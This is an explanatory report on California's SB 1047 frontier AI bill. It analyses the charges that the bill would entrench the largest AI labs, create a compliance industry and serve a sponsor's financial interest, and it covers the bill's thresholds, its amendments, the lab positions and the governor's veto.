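# Regulatory capture and conflict-of-interest charges against California's SB 1047

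## What would SB 1047 have required, and who was behind it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on catastrophic risk from the most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Because it never took effect, all claims about who would have gained from it are predictions based on its text.

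Much of the argument over the bill was about whether the risks were real and whether a state should act on them. Venture investors and free-market analysts also charged that the bill would shield the largest AI companies from competition and create business for firms selling audits and safety tests. They also charged that one of its backers stood to profit personally.

### Which models the bill covered

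The bill placed its duties on the developer of a "covered model". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer) and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost.

The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on additional data. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have become a developer under the bill only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. A startup that spent $2 million adapting a large model would not have met that threshold.

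From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, a state body, would have reset the two computing thresholds by regulation, but it would have had no power over the dollar amounts, which changed only with inflation. Computing gets cheaper over time, and *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, noted that a 10^26 model might one day cost less than $100 million to train. Such models would then fall outside the bill, and covering them again could take new legislation. The committee estimated in June 2024 that the computing threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. The bill was aimed at the next generation of models, which only a handful of companies could afford.

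### What developers would have had to do

Most of the duties depended on the definition of "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

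Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse and build the capability to shut it down promptly. The shutdown duty covered only training runs and copies under the developer's control, not copies of open models that other people had already downloaded. The developer would also have had to adopt a written safety and security protocol. It had to explain how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, describe when the developer would shut the model down, and be specific enough for an outsider to check compliance. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request.

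Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model.

"Reasonable care" is a familiar legal standard that requires a party to act as a careful one would, not to guarantee safety. The bill would have required courts to consider, among other things, how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models. The leading companies' practices would therefore have helped set the standard for everyone else, which is relevant to the charge of capture.

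Other duties were continuing ones:

- The developer had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. Theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) was one example.
- Each year a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance.
- From 1 January 2026 the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. Early versions of the bill had left such audits optional.

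The auditor had to check the developer's compliance but did not have to test the model for dangerous abilities. The bill did require such tests, but developers could run them with their own staff.

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill and could have sued for damages and court orders. Civil penalties against developers would have applied mainly to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

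The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. It would have set up a process for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but only if a later budget paid for it. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the Government Operations Agency's regulations. One seat was for a member of the AI industry and one for a member of the open-source community, and no member could hold a financial interest in an entity the board regulated.

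Opinions differed on how burdensome these requirements were. The Assembly committee called them "not onerous" and stressed that the bill created no licensing regime. The California Chamber of Commerce, in CalChamber (2024), called an earlier version "confusing and infeasible". According to CalMatters (2024), Wiener said the bill was meant to write into law the safety testing that companies had already promised President Biden and other governments they would do.

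### Author, sponsors and opponents

The word "sponsor" causes some confusion here because in Congress it means the legislator whose name is on the bill. In California that legislator is called the author, as Micheli (2024) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*, and a sponsor is usually an outside person or group that brought the legislator the idea or draft language. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a sponsor as one who "develops a measure and advocates its passage". Sponsoring a bill does not give a person or group public office or a vote.

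Some critics of sponsored bills argue that the sponsors end up controlling them. Micheli thinks this misunderstands the process, because the legislature's own lawyers draft every bill and amendment, and the author's staff handle the opposition, the committees and the press. This describes the formal steps fairly but doesn't establish how much influence a sponsor has over the substance, which will vary from bill to bill.

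Wiener authored SB 1047, which had three co-sponsors. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks. In 2023, CAIS organized a one-sentence public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

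Encode Justice, the youth-led group of the activist Sneha Revanur, also backed the bill on safety grounds. The remaining co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action (also listed in the records as Economic Security Project Action), supported it partly to weaken the position of the largest companies. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, the group complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, to the disadvantage of startups. It praised a section of the bill that required transparent pricing and banned price discrimination by cloud companies and developers of covered models. That section addressed the group's concern most directly, but the final text contains no pricing rules.

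Trade associations were the first to oppose the bill. By April 2024 the opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Several companies that the bill would have regulated joined them later. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents and describes Anthropic's late support as "measured". The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two Democratic members of Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also opposed the bill. Its best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award for their work on deep learning.

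### From introduction to veto

The dates and votes below come from the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

| Date (2024) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves it | 8–0 |
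| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, and some of the changes were large. As a result, some criticisms from the spring are accurate about the version they addressed but wrong about the bill that reached the governor.

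The version before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks, with no $100 million cost floor. Before training, a developer would have had to either declare under penalty of perjury that it could rule out dangerous capabilities or accept a longer list of safeguards. The bill had the $100 million floor for new models by June, and gained the $10 million floor for fine-tuning after that month's committee hearing.

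The August amendments dropped a planned regulatory office, the Frontier Model Division, and removed the criminal penalties for perjury. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care. Kohler reports that some supporters of regulation thought the result too weak.

Governor Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Newsom did not mention regulatory capture or anyone's financial interests in the message, so the veto is not evidence that he accepted those charges. He then convened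 a working group on frontier models, and Wiener returned in 2025 with a new bill, SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

### The three charges

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates at the expense of their rivals or the public, whether or not the firms intended it. Both opponents and supporters of SB 1047 worried about capture. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, warned the Senate Judiciary Committee that the CalCompute cluster could come to depend on donations from the regulated companies, and that this could "implicitly facilitate regulatory capture". The final text still allowed private donations if the University of California hosted the cluster.

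A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest could improperly influence their judgment in a role where others rely on it, even if they act entirely in good faith. The bill's ban on financial interests for board members was a standard precaution against such conflicts, but it did not apply to sponsors.

Critics of SB 1047 often ran three different accusations together, and they need different evidence.

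The entrenchment charge is that SB 1047 would have strengthened the largest AI labs by burdening their competitors more than it burdened them. Chamber of Progress was already making a version of this argument in April 2024. Testing the charge requires knowing which companies would have borne the costs and whether the large labs wanted the bill.

The compliance-industry charge is that the bill would have created paying customers for auditors and safety-testing firms. Its strength depends mostly on the wording of the audit clause and on how many developers would have had to buy these services. The charge could be true even if the bill did nothing for the large labs, since they would have paid for the services.

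Critics accused Hendrycks of having a personal stake in SB 1047 because he co-founded the AI security startup Gray Swan while his organization's lobbying arm was sponsoring the bill. Whether he had a conflict of interest depends on his role, what he owned and what he disclosed. He could have had one even if the bill would not have made Gray Swan money.

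## How was the bill supposed to entrench the largest AI labs?

The entrenchment charge rests on an older economic argument about who benefits from regulation. In 1971 the University of Chicago economist George Stigler published "The Theory of Economic Regulation", which challenged the idea that governments regulate solely to correct market failures for the public good. Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now identify it with the idea. They summarize his view as being that firms obtain regulation from government and can use it, among other things, to create barriers for potential competitors.

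Stigler's claim is too sweeping to settle any particular case. A ProMarket essay marking the fiftieth anniversary of his article lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a more modest version that Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, defends. Peltzman accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. One of his examples is the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, since established drug companies can bear the costs more easily than small ones. Another is the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market.

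Economists call this raising rivals' costs, after a 1983 article by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. A large firm can gain from a rule that costs it money, even one it didn't ask for, if the rule costs its competitors more in proportion to their size and the firm earns more from the weaker competition than it spends on compliance.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules find political support. It mentions London's weavers, who in the thirteenth century got a clause on cloth into Magna Carta that protected their trade. The title comes from American laws against selling alcohol. As the Independent Institute explains, Baptists supported these laws because they thought alcohol was evil, and bootleggers gained from them by selling it illegally. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Yandle wrote that a carefully constructed regulation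 can achieve anticompetitive goals while citizens believe that it only serves the public. His theory is about who supports a rule and why, and it doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong about the harm.

The venture investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in June 2023, eight months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. In his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected a few approved AI companies from startups and open-source competitors. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in AI startups and became one of the main opponents of SB 1047.

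### Who made the charge

Anjney Midha (2024), a general partner at a16z, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and a "regressive tax on AI innovation" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview the firm published on 19 June. Midha argued that large companies could afford lawyers and lobbyists to shape the bill's definitions, while startups, academics and open-source developers could not.

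A week earlier, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024) argued that the bill would create "insurmountable barriers to entry". The think tank also saw the "hidden hand of Big Tech" behind many state AI bills, but gave no evidence that the large labs had shaped this one.

Chamber of Progress complained more specifically that the bill favored models built on those of the largest companies over new ones. It made this argument in letters to both houses and on a campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The page also quotes the group Freedom with AI, which thought the bill was an attempt at regulatory capture by the companies "with closed models in the lead". Meta was also one of the largest AI companies, but it released its models openly, so a rule that discouraged open release could hurt it and help its closed competitors.

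Dean Ball, then a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, expected a different kind of capture. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024), published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he predicted that established groups outside the AI industry would take over the regulator.

All these critics wrote before the August amendments. Midha and the Heritage Foundation wrote after the bill gained its $100 million floor, so it is fair to judge their claims against it.

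### Which developers the bill covered

Legislators changed the coverage rules several times. The table below is based on the analyses by the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and on the final text in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024).

| Version | New models covered | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
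| Text heard on 2 April | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance on common benchmarks | Trade associations read the text as covering any fine-tuning by customers |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | Counted as a new model if fine-tuning used over 25 percent of the original model's computing power |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations, with no dollar floor |
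| Final text | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations, if costing more than $10 million |

The similar-performance clause in the April text was the best evidence for the entrenchment charge. Because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, a startup could have matched a model trained with 10^26 operations on a small budget, and the bill would have covered it. One draft compared models with what 10^26 operations would achieve "in 2024", which would have fixed the standard while the cost of reaching that performance fell every year. By the April hearing, Wiener had agreed to remove "in 2024", which the Senate Judiciary Committee said had been left in by mistake.

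The whole clause was gone by 5 June. The Heritage Foundation acknowledged this a week later but still warned that the planned regulator could demand compliance from companies "regardless of their size or resources". This warning is difficult to reconcile with the $100 million floor, which the same article describes. The regulator had no power to change the floor, and a company with few resources could not train a model that expensive.

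Many people seem not to have known that the $100 million threshold could not be lowered. In *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), a defense of the bill, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, cites someone's informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident of this. That is weak evidence, but it fits the published criticism.

Both a16z and the Heritage Foundation also described the computing threshold as a speed, in operations per second, when it was a total for the whole training run. The mistake led a16z's interviewer to suggest that the bill's parameters would have covered an Apple G4 computer from the 1990s, which Midha called a "great historical example". A G4 performed roughly a billion operations per second, so it would have needed about three billion years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations.

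Midha asked a better question about whether the $100 million included salaries, data, earlier training runs, human feedback and the cost of a base model that someone else had trained. The version of the bill in print when he spoke counted only computing power, not salaries or data. For fine-tuned models, the final version counted only the computing power used for the fine-tuning. It did not specify how to treat abandoned or preliminary runs, so a developer close to the threshold would still have needed legal advice.

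### Fixed compliance costs

A safety protocol costs money to write whether the model costs $100 million or $1 billion to train. The same is at least partly true of security measures, tests, compliance statements and audits. This is the basis for Midha's comparison with a regressive tax.

Suppose that compliance costs $5 million per model. The figure is an assumption to show how the arithmetic works, not an estimate.

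| Developer | Spending on computing power for training | Covered by the final text? | Compliance cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $20 million | No | None |
| Newcomer at the threshold | Just over $100 million | Yes | 5 percent |
| Leading lab | $1 billion | Yes | 0.5 percent |

The newcomer's burden is ten times the leading lab's as a share of spending, so the charge is correct that the bill would have favored the largest labs among companies above the threshold. This proportional burden is heaviest just above the threshold. A company that raised its spending from $99 million to $101 million would have incurred the whole $5 million cost, assuming it also passed 10^26 operations.

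The startup pays nothing, the opposite of what Midha and the Heritage Foundation predicted, and gains a small advantage over its larger competitors. Under the April text, it could have had to spend the equivalent of 25 percent of its training budget if its model performed well enough.

Five percent also overstates the newcomer's burden, because a company that spends $100 million on computing power for a model also pays researchers and buys data. A cost of this size seems unlikely to stop a company that could raise $100 million for a single training run. The case that the bill would entrench the largest labs would be stronger if compliance cost $20 million or delayed a release by several months.

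Mowshowitz offered the only figure in the debate for any of these costs, and it covers only audits. He cited a prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000 if the bill became law. He described the market as very lightly traded, so the estimate is little more than an informed guess.

Companies that did very large fine-tuning could have faced a heavier burden than the newcomer in the table. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, and a $5 million compliance cost would be about 17 percent of that. As computing became cheaper, the $10 million floor would have become the effective limit, and compliance would have cost a company just above it close to 50 percent of what it spent on fine-tuning. Mowshowitz expected companies to reach the fine-tuning thresholds rarely, but one that did would have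 given critics a better example of harsh treatment under the bill than an ordinary startup.

Two of the June amendments increased the burden on covered newcomers. Earlier versions had a "limited duty exemption", which freed a developer from most duties if it could give reasonable assurance that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce said the exemption was unusable because developers had to judge a model before training it. The Assembly committee removed the exemption, partly for that reason, and made outside audits compulsory. A covered newcomer would then have had the same basic duties as the leading developers, even if its model was plainly less capable. The 2024 amendments therefore reduced the number of companies covered but raised fixed costs for those that remained.

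The maximum civil penalty rose with the cost of training the model, so the penalties were not regressive. Damages for actual harm were not tied to training cost, and a large award would have been more dangerous to a small company than to Google.

### Would cheaper computing have brought in more companies?

Midha predicted that the computing threshold would soon cover "many more models" than those of the technology giants, because computing was getting cheaper. That would have been true if the threshold had been based on operations alone, but the bill he was discussing also required a model to pass the dollar threshold.

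Cheaper computing would instead have taken models out of the bill's coverage. If the price halved, a company with a $20 million budget could do twice as much training, but it would still spend $20 million, so the bill still wouldn't cover it.

By contrast, the bill would have covered more companies if investment in AI had grown and more of them could afford training runs above $100 million. Each would have come under the bill at the point where the fixed costs were most burdensome. This is a more plausible way for the bill to reach more companies than the one Midha described, although all the companies affected would have been very well funded.

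The power to reset the computing thresholds would have made little difference. Mowshowitz argued that the Government Operations Agency could in practice only raise them, because he was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. In that case, lowering the threshold would have added no models, since those trained with less computing would also have fallen below the bill's $100 million minimum. If prices had stayed higher than he expected, the agency could have covered some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but none that cost less than $100 million.

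### Vague terms and the influence of large firms

The spring text gave more support than Midha did to the argument that large companies would shape the bill's vague terms. The April version required developers of covered models to follow "covered guidance", which included the industry's own best practices. It also required the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to set up confidential forums where developers could share their risk management methods, within the limits of antitrust law. Whatever the drafters intended, these provisions together came close to what Stigler described, because they would have let the leading companies discuss safety practices in private and then made industry practice binding on everyone the bill covered.

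The forums were gone from the bill by June, and the June amendments removed the term "covered guidance". Under the final text, a developer only had to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards. The Government Operations Agency still had to write binding rules for auditors, and it had to take advice from academics, government and the open-source community as well as industry.

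The leading labs could still have influenced what counted as reasonable care, because courts would have compared each developer's safety protocol with those of its peers. If the leading labs had adopted expensive protocols, a newcomer with a simpler one might have looked careless.

This effect would arguably have been limited. The California Legislature made the comparison "relevant but not conclusive", alongside the quality of the developer's own protocol and how well the developer followed it. Developers would also have had to publish redacted versions of their protocols, so a newcomer could have copied much of the leaders' work for free. And the leaders might have set a low standard, which would have been bad for safety but would not have kept competitors out. Mowshowitz worried that normal practice, and therefore what counts as reasonable, might be far too lax.

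### Models built on other companies' models

The Chamber of Progress based its argument on the bill's treatment of "derivative" models, which are copies or modified versions of an existing model. The early text exempted them from most of the bill's duties. A startup that adapted a model from OpenAI or Google would have had few obligations, while one that trained its own covered model would have had to meet all the requirements. The group predicted that more startups would therefore build on the largest companies' models and fewer would try to compete with those companies.

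This was a reasonable concern in April, when the similar-performance clause could have covered a startup's own model. Wiener replied, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, that the vast majority of AI startups would have "zero new duties". The $100 million floor made his claim much more clearly true. From June onward, a startup that trained its own model for $20 million had no more duties than one that adapted a model from OpenAI.

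The difference in treatment mattered only to a company choosing between adapting a model and spending more than $100 million to train one. If adapting a model cost $2 million, the company would save at least $98 million, and avoiding $5 million in compliance costs would add little to that incentive. Startups built on other companies' models because training was expensive, and SB 1047 would have done little to change that.

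Another complaint on the campaign page was that developers of original models would have to report safety incidents involving derivative versions. But the original developers were mostly the large labs, so this duty would have fallen mainly on the companies that the bill was said to favor.

The early text did contain two provisions that could have helped those companies:

- It did not say that a derivative model had to belong to someone else. According to the Assembly committee, a developer could have copied its own model to different hardware, called the copy a derivative and escaped most of the duties. The June amendments made developers responsible for derivatives as well.
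- It told original developers to place "reasonable requirements" on companies that built on their models. This would have given the large labs a legal reason to dictate terms to startups that depended on them. The June amendments deleted it.

Under the final text, a developer could not use a contract to shift its liability under the bill to customers in exchange for access to its products, and any such clause was void. Without this rule, a large lab could have passed its legal risk on to startups that had little power to refuse.

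The August amendments removed the bill's pricing rules, which were meant to help small companies. Wiener's office had promoted the rules together with CalCompute on the California Senate's page about the bill. CalCompute stayed in the bill as a plan without funding.

### Liability and open models

Few startups can afford to train a large model, but many can use one whose weights a larger company has published, because anyone can run and modify it without paying for access. Midha argued that SB 1047 would make publishing weights too risky, because the developer could be liable for what other people did with the model. He compared this to holding a car manufacturer liable for accidents caused by drivers who had modified their cars. If Meta had stopped releasing its models for this reason, startups would have had to pay for access to closed models from companies such as OpenAI. The bill could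 thus have hurt small companies without placing any duties on them.

The technical basis for this concern is sound. The June amendments made the original developer responsible for modified versions of its model until someone else had done 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, nearly a third of the computing power needed for the smallest covered model. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across so much further training. It cited leaked specifications, which it warned might be unreliable, that put GPT-4's training data at about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI said fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behavior with as few as 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data.

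Several changes reduced the developer's exposure:

- The June amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.
- The August change to reasonable care left developers with a duty that they already had under ordinary negligence law.
- The final text counted a harm only if the model "materially" enabled it, and excluded harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.
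- The $10 million floor made a company that did enough expensive fine-tuning responsible for the result. The original developer remained responsible for cheaper modifications, as Mowshowitz reads the bill, although the final definition of a derivative is so badly drafted that it seems to leave most of them out.

Midha also warned that founders and academics would risk "jail time". The June text required some statements under penalty of perjury, so a false certification could have been a crime. It did not make developers criminally liable for other people's misuse of their models. The August amendments removed the perjury provisions.

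*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a campaign page for the bill, said that developers could still release covered models openly after testing them and making a reasonable judgment about the risk. This is accurate but leaves out how difficult that judgment is. Users can remove safeguards from an open model, and its developer, unlike a closed lab, cannot monitor them or withdraw the model. Because courts would have compared developers' protocols with each other, an open developer might have looked less careful than its closed competitors even if it had done everything it could.

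Mowshowitz accepted that this was the one coherent way the bill could hurt small companies. He thought it would happen only if a developer could not release a model openly while taking reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and that such a model should not be released. His argument answers the objection if courts and company lawyers can reliably tell which models are dangerous. If they can't, a cautious company might keep a safe model closed to avoid the legal risk, and competitors with closed models would gain. The amendments made this less likely but did not rule it out, and they weakened this objection less than the other mechanisms critics proposed.

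### A regulator that drifts

Ball worried less about the bill's initial requirements than about what a regulator would do with it over 10 or 20 years. He assumed that AI would eventually threaten the income of politically powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that those groups could pressure regulators.

He then imagined working at the Frontier Model Division. If AI helped someone attack a water plant, the FBI would investigate and the Attorney General would sue the developer, leaving the Division with little to do. If no such attack happened, the Division would have even less to do and would look for ways to prove its value. In his scenario, parents then began to teach their children at home with AI, and public schools lost pupils and staff. Teachers' unions and their allies in the legislature would want someone to act. The Division already regulated the general-purpose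 models the parents were using, so it could re-examine the developers' safety certifications, find them inadequate and help bring a lawsuit. Legislators might reward it with more staff and wider powers.

Ball also pointed out that the June version set no dollar floor for fine-tuned models and let the Division change the computing threshold for them. He saw nothing to stop the Division from lowering the threshold until it covered almost any model used in education or legal services.

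Ball's example describes regulatory capture, but it does not support the charge that the bill would entrench the largest AI labs, because the regulator serves the teachers' unions at the expense of AI companies, among others. Critics who cited capture as one general objection to SB 1047 were combining two different predictions about who would benefit.

The later amendments addressed much of what Ball described. The $10 million floor prevented any regulator from extending the bill to cheap fine-tuned models. The August amendments abolished the Division and redirected most of the reports it would have received to the Attorney General. The Board of Frontier Models remained, but it mainly approved thresholds, auditing rules and risk guidance that developers had to consider but did not have to follow. Mowshowitz, who mentions Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who had warned about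 the Division, thought these changes left far less reason to worry about a regulator expanding its role.

Ball's scenario included a future legislature widening the law, which no amendment could prevent. One reader replied under his article that the legislature could do this anyway. The reader argued that if an AI scandal occurred with no regulator in place, politicians would write a new law in a panic, and it would probably be broader and worse. Mowshowitz made a similar argument about the aftermath of a catastrophe. The two sides disagree about whether an existing law makes later expansion easier or satisfies the demand for it, and the wording of SB 1047 cannot settle that.

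## Did the large AI labs want the bill?

Most of the large AI labs opposed SB 1047, though they would have had good reason to support it if they had wanted it as a barrier against competitors. The table shows each company's position in 2024.

| Company | Position | Main statement |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Opposed | Letter to Wiener, June |
| Google | Opposed | Letter to Wiener, by mid-August |
| Microsoft | Critical | Letter to lawmakers, by mid-August |
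| OpenAI | Opposed | Letter to Wiener, 21 August |
| Anthropic | Did not support the July text; thought the August text probably did more good than harm | Letters of 23 July and 21 August |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, thought California should "probably" pass the bill | Post on X, 26 August |

### The companies against the bill

Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, complained in a letter that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because there were no benchmarks for the safety tests it required. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* also quotes his objection to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Wiener replied that the bill did not cover startups or ban open releases.

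Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to CalMatters. The Reuters explainer *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* (Bensinger, 2024) attributes a similar claim to Meta, but CalMatters quotes the words from Google's letter. CalMatters also groups Microsoft with the bill's critics and mentions a lengthy letter from the company, but doesn't quote it, so Microsoft's exact position is less clear than the others'.

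In a letter written after the August amendments, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with other countries. It warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. It also cited three bills it supported in Congress, on the federal AI Safety Institute, access to research computing and AI education.

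OpenAI did not ask for a change to any particular provision. In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* (2024), the blogger Mowshowitz asks whether OpenAI would have supported an identical federal law. If not, he argues, its one concrete objection, that such a law should be federal, was not its real one. He also thinks none of the three federal bills was a substitute for SB 1047.

The companies lobbied as well as writing letters. Ghaffary (2024), a Bloomberg reporter, found that OpenAI, a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

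### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic matters most to the capture charge because it helped rewrite a bill that would have regulated it. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did "not support SB 1047 in its current form". It promised support only if legislators made all the changes it listed.

Anthropic objected mainly that the state could seek large penalties for an inadequate safety protocol even if the model had harmed nobody. The company thought AI safety was too new a field for a state agency to know which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

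It proposed a different approach:

1. Every developer of a model costing more than $100 million would have to publish a safety protocol, but could decide what to put in it.
2. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly check that developers published their protocols and told the truth about following them.
3. If a catastrophe occurred and a substandard protocol had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

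Anthropic acknowledged that courts would not hold a laptop manufacturer responsible for an attack that a terrorist planned on one of its laptops. It thought AI was different because developers can train a model to refuse to help.

Wiener's August amendments met many of these requests. The table compares Anthropic's letter with the bill's final text and with *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin's list of the amendments. Calvin was a lawyer at the CAIS Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

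| Anthropic's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Sharply limit penalties before any harm occurs | Mostly granted, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders |
| Consider the quality of a developer's protocol when judging reasonable care | Granted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Delete the pricing rules for cloud companies and developers | Granted |
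| Delete the duty of computing clusters to identify large customers | Refused |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Partly granted |
| Remove references to perjury | Granted |
| Cover fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater | Partly granted, with a $10 million floor |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | Refused |

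Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom on 21 August. Anthropic (2024) described the new text as "halfway" between the original bill and its own proposal, and thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain. It still worried about court orders before any harm had occurred and about how the state would write the rules for auditors. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the letter was not an endorsement.

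Mowshowitz thought "halfway" understated Anthropic's success. He estimated that the company got at least 75 percent of what it wanted, weighting each request by how important it seemed to him.

Anthropic influenced the bill, but most of its requests would have reduced the burden on every covered developer, including its competitors. A company trying to keep newcomers out would have had more reason to ask for expensive fixed requirements. The fine-tuning floor that Anthropic proposed also protected smaller companies.

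The pricing rules may be an exception. Economic Security California Action had supported them to protect startups, and removing them helped large cloud companies, including Amazon and Google, which had both invested in Anthropic. However, Calvin attributes the removal to complaints from startups as well as larger companies.

Anthropic also had something to gain from the requirement to adopt a protocol. It already had one, and it told Newsom that some competitors still did not, so the law would have cost them more than it cost Anthropic. But those competitors, such as Meta and xAI, could afford to train a $100 million model, and both had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish similar policies.

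A different worry is that Anthropic helped make the bill too weak. Companies can benefit from regulation that requires little of them, even if it does nothing to keep out competitors. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, was "baffled" that a company so concerned about catastrophic risk opposed almost any enforcement before harm occurred.

A reader responding to the forum post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* questioned how well liability deters disasters that cost more than a company can pay. A company worth $5 billion would lose no more from causing $50 billion of damage than from causing $5 billion. Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of this kind of influence than of a plan to shut out startups.

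### Musk and xAI

Elon Musk said the bill was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass it, according to Fortune (2024). He said he was "just being consistent" with 20 years of calls for AI regulation (Business Insider, *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill*, 2024).

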